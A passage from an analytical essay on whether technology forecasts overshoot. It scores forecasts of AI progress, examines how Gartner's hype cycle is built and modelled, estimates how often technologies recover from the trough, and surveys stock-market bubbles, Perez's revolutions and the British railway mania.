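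The Forecasting Research Institute's newer expert panel shows a similar tendency. In 2026 the Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* judged from recent benchmark results that the panel's median expert was substantially underestimating progress. The Institute also found that within nine months, by that spring, its panellists had raised their expectations of AI's impact.

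People who already expected rapid progress made more accurate forecasts of AI capabilities. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* analyses a survey in which 421 people forecast the state of AI at the end of 2025. Most had some professional or academic experience in AI, and half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030.

| At the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Outcome |
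|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, open-ended machine-learning research tasks (human expert baseline = 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, fixing real software faults | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, professional hacking competitions | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, simple tasks on a computer desktop | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics problems | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
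| Americans naming computers or technology as the country's top problem | 2% | 0.625% |

The benchmark forecasts were close, and their errors had no consistent direction. The large error was in revenue, which is closer to a measure of adoption than of capability. Part of that error came from the survey's outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion, when the true level at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. Many respondents assumed that revenue would double or triple in a year, but even tripling the corrected figure gives only $19.2 billion, and revenue actually grew 4.8-fold. People who expected very fast progress in AI therefore underestimated its revenue only a year ahead, the opposite of what Amara's law predicts. They did overestimate public concern.

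The clearest recent case of short-run overestimation is *AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. In the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), Eli Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario, estimated a multiplier for each of 15 quantitative predictions for 2025. A multiplier of 1 means that reality kept pace with the scenario, and 0.5 means that it moved half as fast. For example, OpenAI was valued at $300 billion when the scenario was published. The scenario had the valuation reach $500 billion two months later, in June, but it took six months, until October. By a simple count of months, that is a third of the predicted pace.

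Lifland and Kokotajlo combined the multipliers by category and arrived at roughly 65%. Weighting all 15 predictions equally would have given a mean of 75%, but seven of them concern computing power, which they thought less informative than the rest. Their estimate later rose to about 75%. A pace of 65% corresponds to a stretch factor of about 1.5, where the stretch factor is the actual time to a milestone divided by the forecast time.

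The results behind the 65% were uneven. The scenario predicted that the best SWE-bench Verified score would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached 74.5%. OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $20 billion, slightly ahead of the predicted $18 billion, and a reply on Second Thoughts, apparently from one of the graders, says that revenue has since run further ahead. The length of coding task that AI could complete 80% of the time grew 1.04 times as fast as in a central run of the group's April 2025 model, but 0.66 times as fast as the line the group had published. The two figures differ because the published graph contained an error.

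The forecast of how much AI speeds up AI research scored badly for a different reason. After publication, a METR experiment found that experienced programmers took longer on their tasks when they could use early-2025 AI tools. The AI Futures Project said that it had therefore overestimated the speed-up in early 2025, and that its estimate for late 2025 was about the same as its original estimate for the start of the year. The starting estimate was too high, which would have lowered the score even if progress during 2025 had been exactly as fast as predicted.

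Lifland and Kokotajlo thought that most of the scenario's qualitative predictions were on pace, such as that AI agents would impress in demonstrations but prove unreliable in practice. Such predictions are easier to satisfy, and the two were grading their own work, though they had no obvious reason to grade their numerical predictions too harshly. The same group then erred in the opposite direction in the autumn of 2026, when the speed-up it inferred from METR's assessment of Anthropic far exceeded its model's forecast.

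### Capability and adoption

For AI capability, the short-run half of Amara's law does not hold as a general rule. Whether people overestimated or underestimated progress depended mainly on how much they had expected. Superforecasters expected too little, enthusiasts in the 2025 survey were roughly right, and progress fell short of an unusually aggressive scenario. Correcting a forecast for short-run optimism therefore requires knowing which of these forecasts it resembles, and the law doesn't help with that because it refers only to "people".

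For adoption, the answer depends on the technology. Where a technology needs vehicles, robots, industrial plant or a city's permission, the recent record supports the law fairly well, and even Brooks, who set out to be sober, was too optimistic. Forecasts of AI companies' revenue, by contrast, have been too low. The two results are compatible because software reaches customers quickly. But revenue is an imperfect measure of adoption, since customers might pay for AI for years before it changes how much they produce. None of these scored forecasts measured that change.

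The long-run half of the law has less evidence for it. Supporting it would require a set of forecasts for 15 or more years ahead that mostly came true early. Kay's remark about electronics suggests this pattern in computing, but the scored record contains no such set for AI or anything else.

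## How the Gartner hype cycle is built and what can produce its shape

The hype cycle makes a more detailed claim than Amara's law about how expectations change over time. Jackie Fenn drew the curve in 1995, during her first year as an analyst at Gartner, for a one-off research note. She borrowed from John Bunyan's religious allegory *The Pilgrim's Progress* when she named its stages. Clients kept asking her when she would update it. Gartner now produces about a hundred hype cycles, each for a particular field, and revises them every year.

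### The axes and the five phases

Gartner's own guide to the chart, *Understanding Gartner's Hype Cycles* (Linden and Fenn, 2003), puts visibility on the vertical axis and maturity on the horizontal one. A later explanation, published with Gartner's *Hype Cycle for Trends Beyond Technology, 2024* (2024), instead says that the vertical axis measures expectations and the horizontal axis relates them to the innovation's proven value over time. Visibility and expectations can move in opposite directions, as when a fatal crash makes self-driving cars more visible but lowers what people expect of them. Shi and Herniman (2023), in *The role of expectation in innovation evolution*, count this ambiguity among the model's weaknesses.

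Neither axis has units. Linden and Fenn explain that each technology has its own vertical scale, which depends on how important people think it is, so two dots at the same height can represent different amounts of hype. For example, a specialised wireless technology at its peak may get less attention than video on demand gets at some other phase.

| Phase | What happens | State of the products (Linden and Fenn) |
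|---|---|---|
| Technology (now "innovation") trigger | A breakthrough, demonstration or press release attracts publicity | Laboratory prototypes, usually nothing to buy |
| Peak of inflated expectations | Press coverage and start-ups multiply, and a few bold firms run trials | Expensive first versions that need a lot of customisation; almost no adoption |
| Trough of disillusionment | Some trials fail publicly, the press loses interest, and suppliers merge or close | Suppliers improve their products; under 5% adoption |
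| Slope of enlightenment | More firms find out where the technology works and where it does not | Second- and third-generation products; adoption climbs from under 5% |
| Plateau of productivity | Mainstream firms buy | Products that work out of the box; about 30% of the target audience has adopted or is adopting |

The word "plateau" is misleading. Linden and Fenn end the chart where adoption is growing fastest, so a technology that has just reached the plateau has yet to gain most of its customers. Shi and Herniman point out that most of the hype curve comes before the adoption curve begins. On this account, the peak and the crash are mainly changes of opinion about something few people have used.

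Linden and Fenn allow exceptions, such as text messaging, for which adoption took off before or during the peak of hype.

### How Gartner places a technology

Gartner's analysts place each technology on the curve by consensus, weighing hype against maturity. Linden and Fenn write that hype counts for more in the early phases, when little else is known, and that evidence of performance and adoption matters more later. In interviews, analysts have said that one person, usually the analyst who covers the technology, is responsible for its position. That analyst draws on supplier briefings, conversations with clients, market forecasts, press coverage and Google Trends, then defends the position to colleagues. Hundreds of people take part in the discussion for some charts.

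This process probably filters out some individual enthusiasm, but it has its own distortions. Analysts have said they avoid moving a dot backwards because that would admit a mistake, though they occasionally do it. "Edge AI" (running AI on local devices) moved back between the 2023 and 2024 charts for AI. One analyst also described a rule that limits a technology to three years on a chart, to make room for new ones. A dot may therefore disappear even if nobody decided that the technology had failed.

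Gartner reserves the research behind the charts for paying clients, and it publishes no formula that would let an outsider work out a technology's position from the evidence. In *Quantifying the Hype Cycle*, Choi and Geum (2025) object that the chart relies on expert opinion and "lacks a quantitative foundation". They propose measuring technological progress, the market and expectations separately, which would at least show which of the three had changed a technology's position.

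Gartner stretched the idea a long way in its 2024 trends chart, which includes geopolitical unrest as a theme. Expectations about unrest can rise and fall, but it is hard to see what it would mean for unrest to mature.

Since the horizontal axis has no dates, Gartner labels each dot with the number of years its analysts expect the technology to take to reach the plateau: less than 2, 2 to 5, 5 to 10, or more than 10. Another label marks technologies they expect to become obsolete before then. The year ranges are the only dated forecasts on the chart, and they concern adoption, so a laboratory could build a working version of a technology labelled "more than 10 years" next year without contradicting the forecast.

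The 2003 guide distinguishes technologies by speed:

| Type | Time through the cycle | Typical signs | Examples given in 2003 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast-track | 2–4 years | High value, easy to use, several strong suppliers, runs on existing infrastructure, spreads from consumers to firms | Instant messaging, text messaging |
| Normal | 5–8 years | Few obstacles | None |
| Long-fuse | One or two decades | Public fascination far ahead of real abilities, unsolved basic science, regulation, new infrastructure, scarce skills, reorganised business processes | E-mail, the internet, nanotechnology |

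Gartner now says that three to five years is common, but does not explain whether technologies have sped up or the estimate has changed. According to Linden and Fenn, fast-track technologies skip the peak and the trough, so they do not follow the curve.

Linden and Fenn's guide lists artificial intelligence among the "phoenixes", technologies that cycle repeatedly between peak and trough. Chatbots, however, show most of the fast-track signs, since they are easy to use, run in a web browser and reached consumers before firms. Both descriptions can be right if "AI" covers several technologies. The guide places speech recognition on the slope in call centres but in the trough on desktop computers. A claim that AI is in the trough therefore needs to specify which AI technology it means, and for what use.

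Linden and Fenn also describe "ghosts", which work but find too few users, as well as technologies that are replaced by rivals or absorbed into other products. These categories are realistic, but they let an analyst describe almost any history as a hype cycle or a special case of one, which makes the general claim difficult to refute.

### A bell curve plus an S-curve

The usual mathematical account treats the chart as the sum of two curves. *Semantic Web and Software Agents* (2025) presents it this way, following a 2010 paper by Martin Steinert and Larry Leifer. One curve is a burst of excitement that rises and dies away. The other is an S-curve of maturity, which starts slowly because early investment in a technology brings little improvement. With V for visibility (or expectations) and t for years since the trigger, one version is:

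V(t) = H exp(−(t − h)² / 2s²) + M / (1 + exp(−k(t − m)))

In the first term, H is the height of the excitement, h is the year it peaks, and s is how long it lasts. The second term is the S-curve from the model of Amara's law, with the same k (steepness) and m (halfway year), but it levels off at M instead of 100.

In this invented example, excitement reaches H = 60 in year h = 3, with s = 1.5, and the technology is eventually worth M = 40, with k = 0.8. The table compares a technology that matures late (m = 8), one that matures early (m = 4), and one that is never worth anything (M = 0).

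| Year | Late maturity | Early maturity | Never matures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24.8 | 28.0 | 24.7 |
| 3 | 60.7 | 72.4 | 60.0 |
| 5 | 28.0 | 52.3 | 24.7 |
| 6 | 14.8 | 41.4 | 8.1 |
| 7 | 14.1 | 38.4 | 1.7 |
| 8 | 20.2 | 38.7 | 0.2 |
| 10 | 33.3 | 39.7 | 0.0 |
| 12 | 38.4 | 39.9 | 0.0 |

Only the technology that matures late follows Gartner's curve. By year 6 the excitement about it has almost gone, while its maturity has barely begun to add to its visibility, which bottoms out at about 13 in the middle of year 7. The technology that matures early has the same burst of excitement, but its real merits support its visibility as the excitement fades. Visibility falls to about 38 and stays near 40, so there is a peak and practically no trough. The depth of the trough therefore depends on the gap between the end of the excitement and the arrival of a useful product.

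Visibility falls only while excitement is dropping faster than maturity is rising. At its steepest, the bell curve drops by about 0.61H/s a year, which is 24 points here, and the S-curve can climb by at most Mk/4, which is 8 points, so some decline is inevitable. If the excitement were only a third as high (H = 20) and the final value were 100, with maturity arriving in year 4, the steepest drop would be 8 points a year, and maturity would be rising by about 19 points a year at that moment. Visibility would then rise throughout, as Linden and Fenn say it does for fast-track technologies.

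In the late case, visibility falls by more than three-quarters over the years between the peak and the trough, while maturity rises roughly 13-fold, from 0.7 to about 9.3. A company that dropped the technology in the trough would be abandoning a much better product than the one that excited it at the peak.

The height of the curve is also a poor measure of maturity because visibility is about 28 shortly after year 1, in year 5 and again in year 9, when the late technology has reached 0.4%, 8% and 69% of its final value. An analyst needs something other than visibility to tell which part of the curve the technology is on. A more worrying problem is that in year 5 visibility is 28.0 for the technology that will recover and 24.7 for the one that will never succeed (last column), a difference that no reading of press coverage would detect.

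The formula describes the curve without explaining it. It has six adjustable numbers, enough to fit most histories that rise, fall and rise again, and it adds excitement to maturity as if they were measured in the same units. It also doesn't connect the two, so nothing about the technology determines when the excitement ends. *Semantic Web and Software Agents* acknowledges that the literature has only sketched how the two curves interact.

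### Models in which the curve emerges by itself

A better explanation would start from how people or technologies behave and derive the curve from that. *A simple interpretation of the growth of scientific/technological research impact* (2014) does this for technologies that come mainly out of science. Its inputs are a logistic curve for the growth of the science and the rate at which researchers publish, used as a measure of early impact. Its main assumption is that technology builds on all the knowledge accumulated so far, so the technology curve is the running total of the scientific one. Together these give hype-type curves. Under this assumption, a larger burst of research leads to a larger technology later, so early excitement would help predict the technology's eventual size, which it can't do in the two-curve formula because H and M are independent.

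*Opinion formation dynamics* (Hashemi, Gallay and Hongler, 2019) instead models how opinions spread. It represents collective expectation as the number of tokens in a public pool, where each token is a piece of information about an innovation. New tokens, all enthusiastic, arrive at an average rate λ. Experts remove tokens at a rate of up to μ, always taking the one that has waited longest. If it has waited less than a threshold T, it is still enthusiastic and goes back into the pool as new. If it has waited longer, the innovation's flaws have had time to emerge, so the token has turned sceptical and the expert discards it.

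Suppose that 20 tokens arrive each month, the experts can read 60 a month, and a token turns sceptical after 12 months unread. At first the pool is small, so the experts reach every token quickly and return it to the pool, which grows by 20 a month. In month 36 the pool holds 720 tokens, and a token that enters then will wait 12 months. It reaches an expert in month 48, when the pool holds 960. From then on the experts discard all 60 tokens they read each month while only 20 arrive, so the pool shrinks by 40 a month. It is back at 720 in month 54, but the experts spend another year reading tokens that entered while it was above that level, so the decline stops only in month 66, at 240.

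The crash comes from the delay. Doubts are already present in the pool while the total is still rising, but they have no effect until somebody reads them. Hashemi and colleagues show that the drop from peak to trough is always Tμ, which is 720 in this example. With a climb of 20 a month and a fall of 40, a full cycle from one trough to the next should take 54 months. (Their printed formula for the length gives 38, because of one denominator that looks like a misprint.)

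The model does not include the quality of the technology, so a superb innovation and a worthless one crash at the same moment if people talk about them at the same rate. It also has no plateau, because after the trough the pool fills again and the same peak and crash repeat indefinitely. Hashemi and colleagues use a single cycle and say that they are modelling only the social component, not maturity. Their model can therefore account for the peak and the trough, but not for the recovery.

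They also ask how quickly an observer could tell that the peak has passed. Every rule for spotting the turn trades speed against false alarms. When false alarms are rare, the average delay grows with the logarithm of the time between them, so making them ten times rarer adds a fixed amount to the delay. The delay is longer when the signal is noisy or the drop is small. Someone who declares a boom over after a few bad weeks will often be wrong.

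*Modeling Hype* (2026) includes technical progress in a system dynamics model, which simulates quantities that feed back on one another over time. The four quantities are the technology's capability, expectations, media attention and adoption. Expectations adjust to perceived performance, but media coverage and social signals can amplify them. Adoption affects how much money is reinvested in development, which raises capability through learning, with diminishing returns as the technology approaches its limit. In preliminary simulations, expectations overshoot, adoption slows for a while after performance disappoints, and both recover as capability improves. The depth and timing of the trough depend strongly on how responsive the media are, how slowly expectations adjust and how fast developers learn.

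This model is the most favourable to Gartner because the recovery follows real improvement. Unlike the two-curve formula, it also allows disappointment to slow the technology down, through its effect on reinvestment. But the model has not yet been calibrated against any industry, and the paper's abstract describes the evidence for hype cycles as mixed.

*Sociological Cycles* (2023) instead treats the curve as a damped oscillation, like a swing pushed once and left alone, and calls the sum of two curves an "artificial composite". In this model, expectations rise above reality, the gap pulls them back, and they fall below it. Each overshoot is smaller than the last as people learn.

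In *Mirage of maturity*, Akiyama, Long and Yoshida (2026) make the strongest claim, that social dynamics alone can generate the whole curve, including the recovery, regardless of the technology's maturity or diffusion.

A rule much simpler than a realistic model of society can show how this could happen, though it is an illustration and not their model. Suppose a technology is worth 40 on some scale and never improves. Each year expectations change for two reasons. Enthusiasm and gloom feed on themselves, so 80% of last year's change carries over. Experience also moves expectations towards 40, by half the remaining gap. Starting from zero, expectations rise by 20 in the first year and 26 in the second. They reach 66 in year 4, fall to 23 in year 8, and are back at 39 by year 10. An observer in year 10 would see a technology climbing the slope of enlightenment, although the product has not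 changed.

The same rule then produces a second, lower peak of 51 in year 12 before the swings die down. Gartner's smooth curve has no second peak, though Linden and Fenn mention one when they describe the press hyping a technology again just before wider adoption begins.

These models show that the curve's shape cannot establish whether real recoveries are social or come from technical progress. Modellers choose rules and numbers that produce the curve, so a model that does so without technical progress is not, for that reason alone, better supported than one that includes it. Deciding between the two explanations requires measuring performance or adoption directly.

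### What a position on the chart can say

If expectations can rise, crash and recover while a technology stands still, then its position on the curve is weak evidence of its maturity. This applies most strongly to the left half of the chart, where analysts rely mainly on hype, according to Linden and Fenn. A position near the peak shows that people are excited about the technology, which is already clear from newspapers. A position on the plateau is more informative because analysts have adoption figures by then, but the curve adds little to those figures.

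The chart can also influence what it describes. Suppliers sometimes adjust their plans to suit it, and a former adviser to large American banks recalls that the banks spent their innovation budgets partly according to Gartner's charts. If clients buy a technology because its dot has moved to the right, adoption will rise and the dot's position will look accurate.

The best defence of Gartner's chart is that it is a guide for buyers, not a law of nature. Linden and Fenn's main lesson is that firms should not buy a technology because it is fashionable, or ignore it because it has gone out of fashion. They advise even firms with a high appetite for risk to adopt before the trough only if the technology matters strategically, and cautious firms generally to wait. For choosing between technologies, they recommend other tools, such as scorecards. CMSWire, a trade publication, notes that Gartner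 supplies a separate maturity rating with seven categories, so clients need not infer maturity from the curve. Gartner's disclaimer describes its publications as opinions that readers should not take as "statements of fact".

This is a good defence of the buying advice, which assumes only that public excitement is a poor guide to whether a product is ready. The social models support that assumption. If excitement can come and go for reasons unrelated to the product, a buyer has more reason to test the product and ignore the excitement.

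The defence does not cover everything Gartner has claimed, though. The 2003 guide predicts that most technologies will "inevitably" go through overenthusiasm and disillusionment because, it says, human nature stays the same while technologies change. The advice to look again during the trough also assumes that a fair number of technologies climb out of it, since a buyer who waits for a recovery that never comes has wasted time and perhaps money. A sceptic who uses the chart to change a forecast of AGI, rather than to buy software, needs the whole curve, including the recovery, to be true of most technologies. Testing that requires following a large number of them from the trigger onwards.

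## How many technologies follow the curve

Gartner has published a chart of emerging technologies every year since 1995, so anyone can trace a technology through the old charts to see whether it reached the plateau, but few people have tried. In 2016 Michael Mullany, an investor at the venture-capital firm Icon Ventures, searched for such a retrospective, found nothing useful and wrote *8 Lessons from 20 Years of Hype Cycles* himself. Icon Ventures says on its website that Gartner's predictions held up "Not that well."

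### Following technologies through Gartner's charts

Even the technologies on the 1995 chart had very different outcomes. Object-oriented programming, a way of structuring software, became so ordinary that people stopped noticing it. "Emergent computing" disappeared. Speech recognition looked nearly ready but took decades longer to mature.

Mullany's main analysis covered all 17 charts from 2000 to 2016, according to a passage quoted in *Hype cycles, heroic journeys and the wizards of innovation*. The charts contain more than 200 technologies, dozens of which appear on only one chart. He concluded that the median technology doesn't follow the hype cycle. He thinks people believe it does because they unconsciously remember past predictions as better than they were, and because they remember the technologies that succeeded, which are all around them.

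The Economist extended his work in *Artificial intelligence is losing hype* (2024), adding its own calculations to Gartner's placements. It estimated that "maybe a fifth" of technologies went from innovation through excitement and despondency to widespread adoption. Of those that fell into the trough, six in ten did not rise again.

If 40% of the technologies that entered the trough recovered, and those recoveries make up 20% of all technologies, then half of all technologies entered the trough. This assumes that both figures describe the same set of technologies. Out of every 100, about 20 completed the cycle, 30 entered the trough and did not recover, and 50 never entered it. The last group includes successes that had no boom and technologies that disappeared before anyone became disillusioned with them.

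The most useful base rates for the hype cycle are about 20% for a technology at its trigger and about 40% for one already in the trough. Someone who argues that a technology will recover because it is in the trough is treating as certain something that happened less than half the time.

Both rates are uncertain. The article gives no sample size and doesn't define widespread adoption. Ethan Mollick of the University of Pennsylvania told The Economist that it is hard to say much definitively about "vibe-based data". Gartner's analysts also place technologies on the curve by judgement, and they sometimes reverse a placement. THE Journal's *Cloud AI Slides to Rock Bottom in Gartner 'Hype Cycle'* (2024) reports that in 2024 they moved cloud AI services, which firms rent over the internet, from the slope back to the trough. A count done a year earlier would have recorded a recovery.

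Analysts may also start following a technology late. Gerard, a system administrator and a critic of blockchain, points out that smartphones appeared on the slope in 2006 without having been at a peak. Cloud computing is The Economist's leading example of a technology that spread with no euphoria and no bust, yet Gartner had placed it at the peak in 2009. Either the analysts saw a boom that The Economist did not, or they had to place it somewhere on the curve because Gartner uses the same one for every technology.

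Technologies that disappear from Gartner's charts are the hardest to classify. Gartner reportedly limits how long a technology stays on a chart, so one that disappears may have failed, succeeded or run out of time. If 100 technologies enter the trough and 40 visibly recover, the apparent recovery rate is 40%. If 15 of the other 60 recovered after Gartner dropped them, the true rate is 55%. Slow technologies cause a similar error. In 2005 a researcher would probably have counted speech recognition as a failure, though it later became widely used.

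Other biases raise the count. Analysts are reluctant to move a dot backwards, and the chart gives them no way to record a technology that rose steadily or stood still. Even with these biases, the completion rate is only a fifth, which is poor evidence for Gartner's 2003 claim that most technologies inevitably go through overenthusiasm and disillusionment.

Academic researchers have mostly tested Gartner's method instead of counting outcomes. Steinert and Leifer (2010), in *Scrutinizing Gartner's hype cycle approach*, followed 46 energy and utility technologies through the charts for 2003 to 2009. They then checked three of them (tidal power, solar panels and power stations that turn coal into gas before burning it) against outside data, using counts of news articles to measure visibility and counts of search requests to measure public interest. They strongly criticised Gartner's approach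 and recommended that Gartner adopt a mathematical model so that analysts could measure a technology's position. Their sample can't give a completion rate, because the charts covered seven years and Gartner's guide allows some technologies one or two decades to get through the cycle.

Steinert later returned to the question with Ozgur Dedehayir. In *The hype cycle model* (2016), they searched Gartner's databases for technologies that had gone through a peak, a disappointment and a recovery, and found inconsistencies in Gartner's reports. They suggested that researchers could look for these patterns within existing models of a technology's life cycle, without necessarily keeping Gartner's model. Badenhorst, Mashabane and colleagues reviewed the literature in *Does Gartner's Hype Cycle Theory Match Practice?* (2025). They also found multiple inconsistencies and listed flaws in how Gartner gathers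 information, but still saw some benefits in the model.

There is better evidence that hype itself is common. Shi and Herniman describe a study of Dutch biofuels in which researchers analysed several thousand public statements from 2000 to 2008 and found signs of a hype cycle in all three technologies they followed. *Comparing technological hype cycles* (van Lente, Spitters and Peine, 2013) looks at internet telephony, gene therapy and high-temperature superconductors, and finds that the patterns of hype varied a great deal and that some fields coped with disappointment better than others. Comparisons like this can help explain why one field recovers and another does not, but they can't show how often hype occurs, because researchers choose fields they already know were hyped.

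### Survivorship bias

Survivorship bias is the mistake of drawing conclusions only from cases that came through some selection. A technology can boom or not, and it can deliver or not, which gives four outcomes:

| Outcome | Examples |
|---|---|
| Boomed and delivered | Railways, the internet |
| Boomed and died, at least so far | Web3 (a proposed internet built on blockchains), a 3D printer in every home, carbon nanotubes |
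| Delivered without a boom | Cloud computing, solar power and social media, according to The Economist |
| Neither boomed nor delivered | Mostly forgotten |

People who defend the hype cycle from memory draw mainly on the first row, where every boom led to a recovery. They use railways and the internet every day, and both had famous crashes. Hardly anyone thinks about carbon nanotubes, and a technology that spread quietly doesn't make much of a story.

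Gerard argues that the curve itself has this bias. He traces the curve to a 1992 article by Howard Fosdick in *Enterprise Systems Journal*, whose graph showed publicity for a new technology peaking well before the technology is useful to an IT department. Fosdick wrote that only technologies with a future would get the growth that all suppliers promise, and he advised readers on telling them apart from the rest. On Gerard's account, Gartner's adaptation combined the publicity that technologies in general receive with the later growth of the successful ones, which makes recovery look like the normal next step.

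Gerard wrote this as a scornful answer to blockchain promoters who cited the curve whenever prices fell, but his point doesn't depend on his view of blockchain. By definition, a technology in the trough has shown little evidence yet that it will recover, so the curve is least informative at the stage when people most want to cite it.

### Bubbles in share prices

Unlike Gartner's charts, share prices don't depend on an analyst's opinion of where a technology stands. *Two Centuries of Innovations and Stock Market Bubbles* (Sorescu et al., 2018) examined 51 major innovations introduced between 1825 and 2000 and found that, in 73% of cases, shares of the companies behind them went through a bubble after the innovation went on sale. Bubbles were larger when the innovation was more radical, when the public knew more about it at launch, and when it could support other industries, as smartphones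 support the makers of apps.

The researchers define a bubble as a rapid rise in share prices followed by a decline. This is looser than the usual definition because it doesn't require overpricing. A company whose shares doubled on good news and fell back on bad news could qualify even if every investor behaved sensibly. In *A study of 175 years of stock market activity* (2018), a press release from the study's publisher, INFORMS, the researchers say that earlier work mostly identified bubbles by looking back at price swings, while they used statistical tests. The tests make the count less arbitrary, but they don't establish that anyone overpaid.

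In their results, the innovating companies' shares outperformed the market from the start of a bubble to its end, which suggests that many investors did not do badly. This applies to people who held the shares throughout, and anyone who bought at the top still did badly. The companies also tended to issue new shares during the bubble, and they raised more when the bubble was larger. So a company may already have the money to develop the technology further when the crash comes.

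Brent Goldfarb and David Kirsch of the University of Maryland use a stricter definition. They had been unable to find any study that systematically compared bubbles with occasions when a bubble could have formed and didn't. They compare this gap to a horse breeder who studies the diets of champions without checking what the losers ate. Goldfarb and Kirsch, in *Bubbles and Crashes* (2019), therefore started from a list of major innovations, 58 of them from 1850 to 1970, and looked for the ones with bubbles and the ones without. (The publisher's summary gives 88 technologies, the book's introduction 58.)

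Goldfarb and Kirsch call a large rise and fall in prices a "boom and bust episode". They count it as a bubble only if many novice investors also entered the market and people were buying into an identifiable story about the technology's future. A researcher therefore has to use old newspapers and company histories to find out who bought the shares and why, which makes any count more of a judgement. They use the sample mainly to work out when bubbles form, and name four conditions that make one more likely: uncertainty about who will profit from the technology, companies whose fortunes depend almost entirely on it, a persuasive story, and inexperienced investors who can buy in.

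Whether the telephone had a bubble depends on the definition. In mid-1879, three years after Alexander Graham Bell demonstrated his invention, National Bell could get only $50 for shares with a face value of $100. Within months of settling its dispute with Western Union, the dominant telegraph company, it sold the last shares in the issue for $600. Twelve people held 56% of the company, and the public could hardly buy in before 1881, so novices weren't driving the price. Goldfarb and Kirsch used old Boston newspapers to reconstruct a continuous price for the later period. The shares rose from $145 in October 1881 to $296 in March 1883, fell to about $150 by the summer of 1884, and later recovered to between $200 and $230. A test that looks only for a rise and a fall might well count this as a bubble, but the price changes could equally have been reasonable reactions to news about Bell's patents.

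Radio is a clearer case. A share in the Radio Corporation of America (RCA) cost $43 in January 1926, $568 at its peak in September 1929 and $15 in 1932, a fall of 97% from the peak. Allowing for dividends, the price didn't return to its 1929 level until the 1960s, by which time RCA made most of its money from television. Radio was a success with listeners throughout, so investors who believed in its future were right about the technology even though they lost money.

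### Perez's sequence of revolutions

The economist Carlota Perez has the best-known theory of why a crash might be a normal stage on a technology's way to widespread use. Her 2002 book *Technological Revolutions and Financial Capital* describes five revolutions since 1771: mechanised cotton-spinning and canals; steam and railways; steel, electricity and heavy engineering; oil, cars and mass production; and information technology. Each takes roughly half a century to work through the economy, passing through the same stages in the same order.

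During *installation*, investors back the new industries and companies start building the infrastructure they need. This ends in a *frenzy*, when finance grows faster than real production, share prices no longer reflect profits, and companies build more than customers will pay for. A *crash* follows, then a turning point in which governments respond to the damage by changing regulations and institutions. During *deployment*, industrial companies take the lead from financiers and the technology spreads through the rest of the economy, using infrastructure that others have already paid for.

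Morck (2021) suggests that economies prone to manias might do better in the long run. Corporate research benefits society several times as much as it benefits the company that pays for it, so companies do too little of it. A mania that pours money into a fashionable technology could offset some of that shortfall, even though the investors lose. Economics Observatory's *Are we in the middle of a tech bubble* draws on Perez and on Goldfarb and Kirsch to explain that overpricing can last because there is little concrete information with which to value the companies and because talk of a "new era" brings in naive investors.

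The main objection to Perez is that she has only five cases and chose them knowing what had happened. Even in a random sample, a pattern that held for only 55% of technologies would fit all five about one time in twenty. Her sample isn't random, because a technology has to transform the economy to get onto her list. The list therefore leaves out any technology that went through a frenzy and a crash and then faded, so it can't show that a frenzy and a crash make deployment more likely.

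Perez's dates also leave a lot of freedom. The turning point lasted about two years after the British railway crash of the 1840s, and up to 14 years in the United States after 1929. For information technology, she first identified the crash of 2000 as the turning point, then after 2008 treated the crashes of 2000 and 2008 as one episode. The historical pattern doesn't tell a forecaster whether AI is a sixth revolution, still being installed, or part of the fifth, in which case deployment may already be under way.

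### What each sample leaves out

Each of these researchers could see only some of the outcomes:

| Source | Sample | Boomed and delivered | Boomed and died | Delivered without a boom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mullany; *Artificial intelligence is losing hype* | Technologies on Gartner's charts | Yes | Yes, but mixed with technologies that Gartner dropped for other reasons | Only if Gartner listed them |
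| Steinert and Leifer | 46 energy and utility technologies, 2003–2009 | Few, because seven years is too short | Few, for the same reason | Few, for the same reason |
| van Lente and colleagues | Three hyped fields | Single cases | Single cases | No |
| Sorescu and colleagues | 51 major innovations | Yes (73%) | No | Yes (27%) |
| Goldfarb and Kirsch | 58 major innovations | Yes | No | Yes |
| Perez | Five revolutions | Yes (all five) | No | No |

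The finance study compares successful technologies that had a boom with successful ones that didn't, but it includes almost no failures, since an innovation that came to nothing would hardly count as major. Its 73% is therefore the share of successful technologies that had a bubble. Someone looking at a boom today wants to know the share of booms that lead to a successful technology, which depends partly on how often failed technologies have booms.

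The share of booms that lead to success depends on how many failed technologies also boom. Suppose, as an invented example, that 500 technologies appear, 100 eventually deliver, and 73 of those 100 boom on the way. If 40% of the 400 failures also boom, that adds 160 booms, and 73 of the 233 booms, or 31%, lead to success. If 10% of the failures boom, the share is 73 of 113, or 65%. If 73% of the failures boom, the same rate as the successes, the share is 20%. That is the success rate for all 500 technologies, so a boom would not help an observer predict success.

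Only the counts from Gartner's charts include many failures, and The Economist's estimate of 40% for technologies that have crashed lies between the first two cases. But Gartner lists things as narrow as cloud AI services, and a machine able to do most paid work may not belong in the same reference class. The lists of major innovations look more suitable, but putting AI among them assumes that it will succeed.

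These figures also leave out timing. The Economist estimated how many technologies came back from the trough, but not how long they took. Forecasting a date requires knowing that interval, and the best-documented cases for measuring it, railways and the internet, are the least typical because of survivorship bias.

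## Railway mania and the dot-com bubble

Railways and the internet are good cases for measuring how late a technology's promised results arrive, because promoters made forecasts with dates and historians have since reconstructed much of what followed. The delay depends heavily on the promise being measured. British railways took about eight years longer than their promoters had forecast to reach the predicted revenue, but nearly thirty years after the boom they still earned less than half the return shareholders had hoped for.

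### What the railway promoters forecast

Britain's first modern passenger railway, between Liverpool and Manchester, opened in 1830. A wave of new companies followed in the mid-1830s, and a much larger one began in 1843. Railway companies needed Parliament's permission to build a line, because only Parliament could force landowners to sell, so the number of applications is a rough measure of enthusiasm. Campbell and Turner (2012), in *Dispelling the Myth of the Naive Investor during the British Railway Mania*, count 63 applications in 1843, 199 in 1844 and another 562 by the end of 1845. Parliament authorised 805 miles of railway in 1844, 2,700 in 1845 and 4,538 in 1846. At the end of 1845 the network was only about 2,400 miles long.

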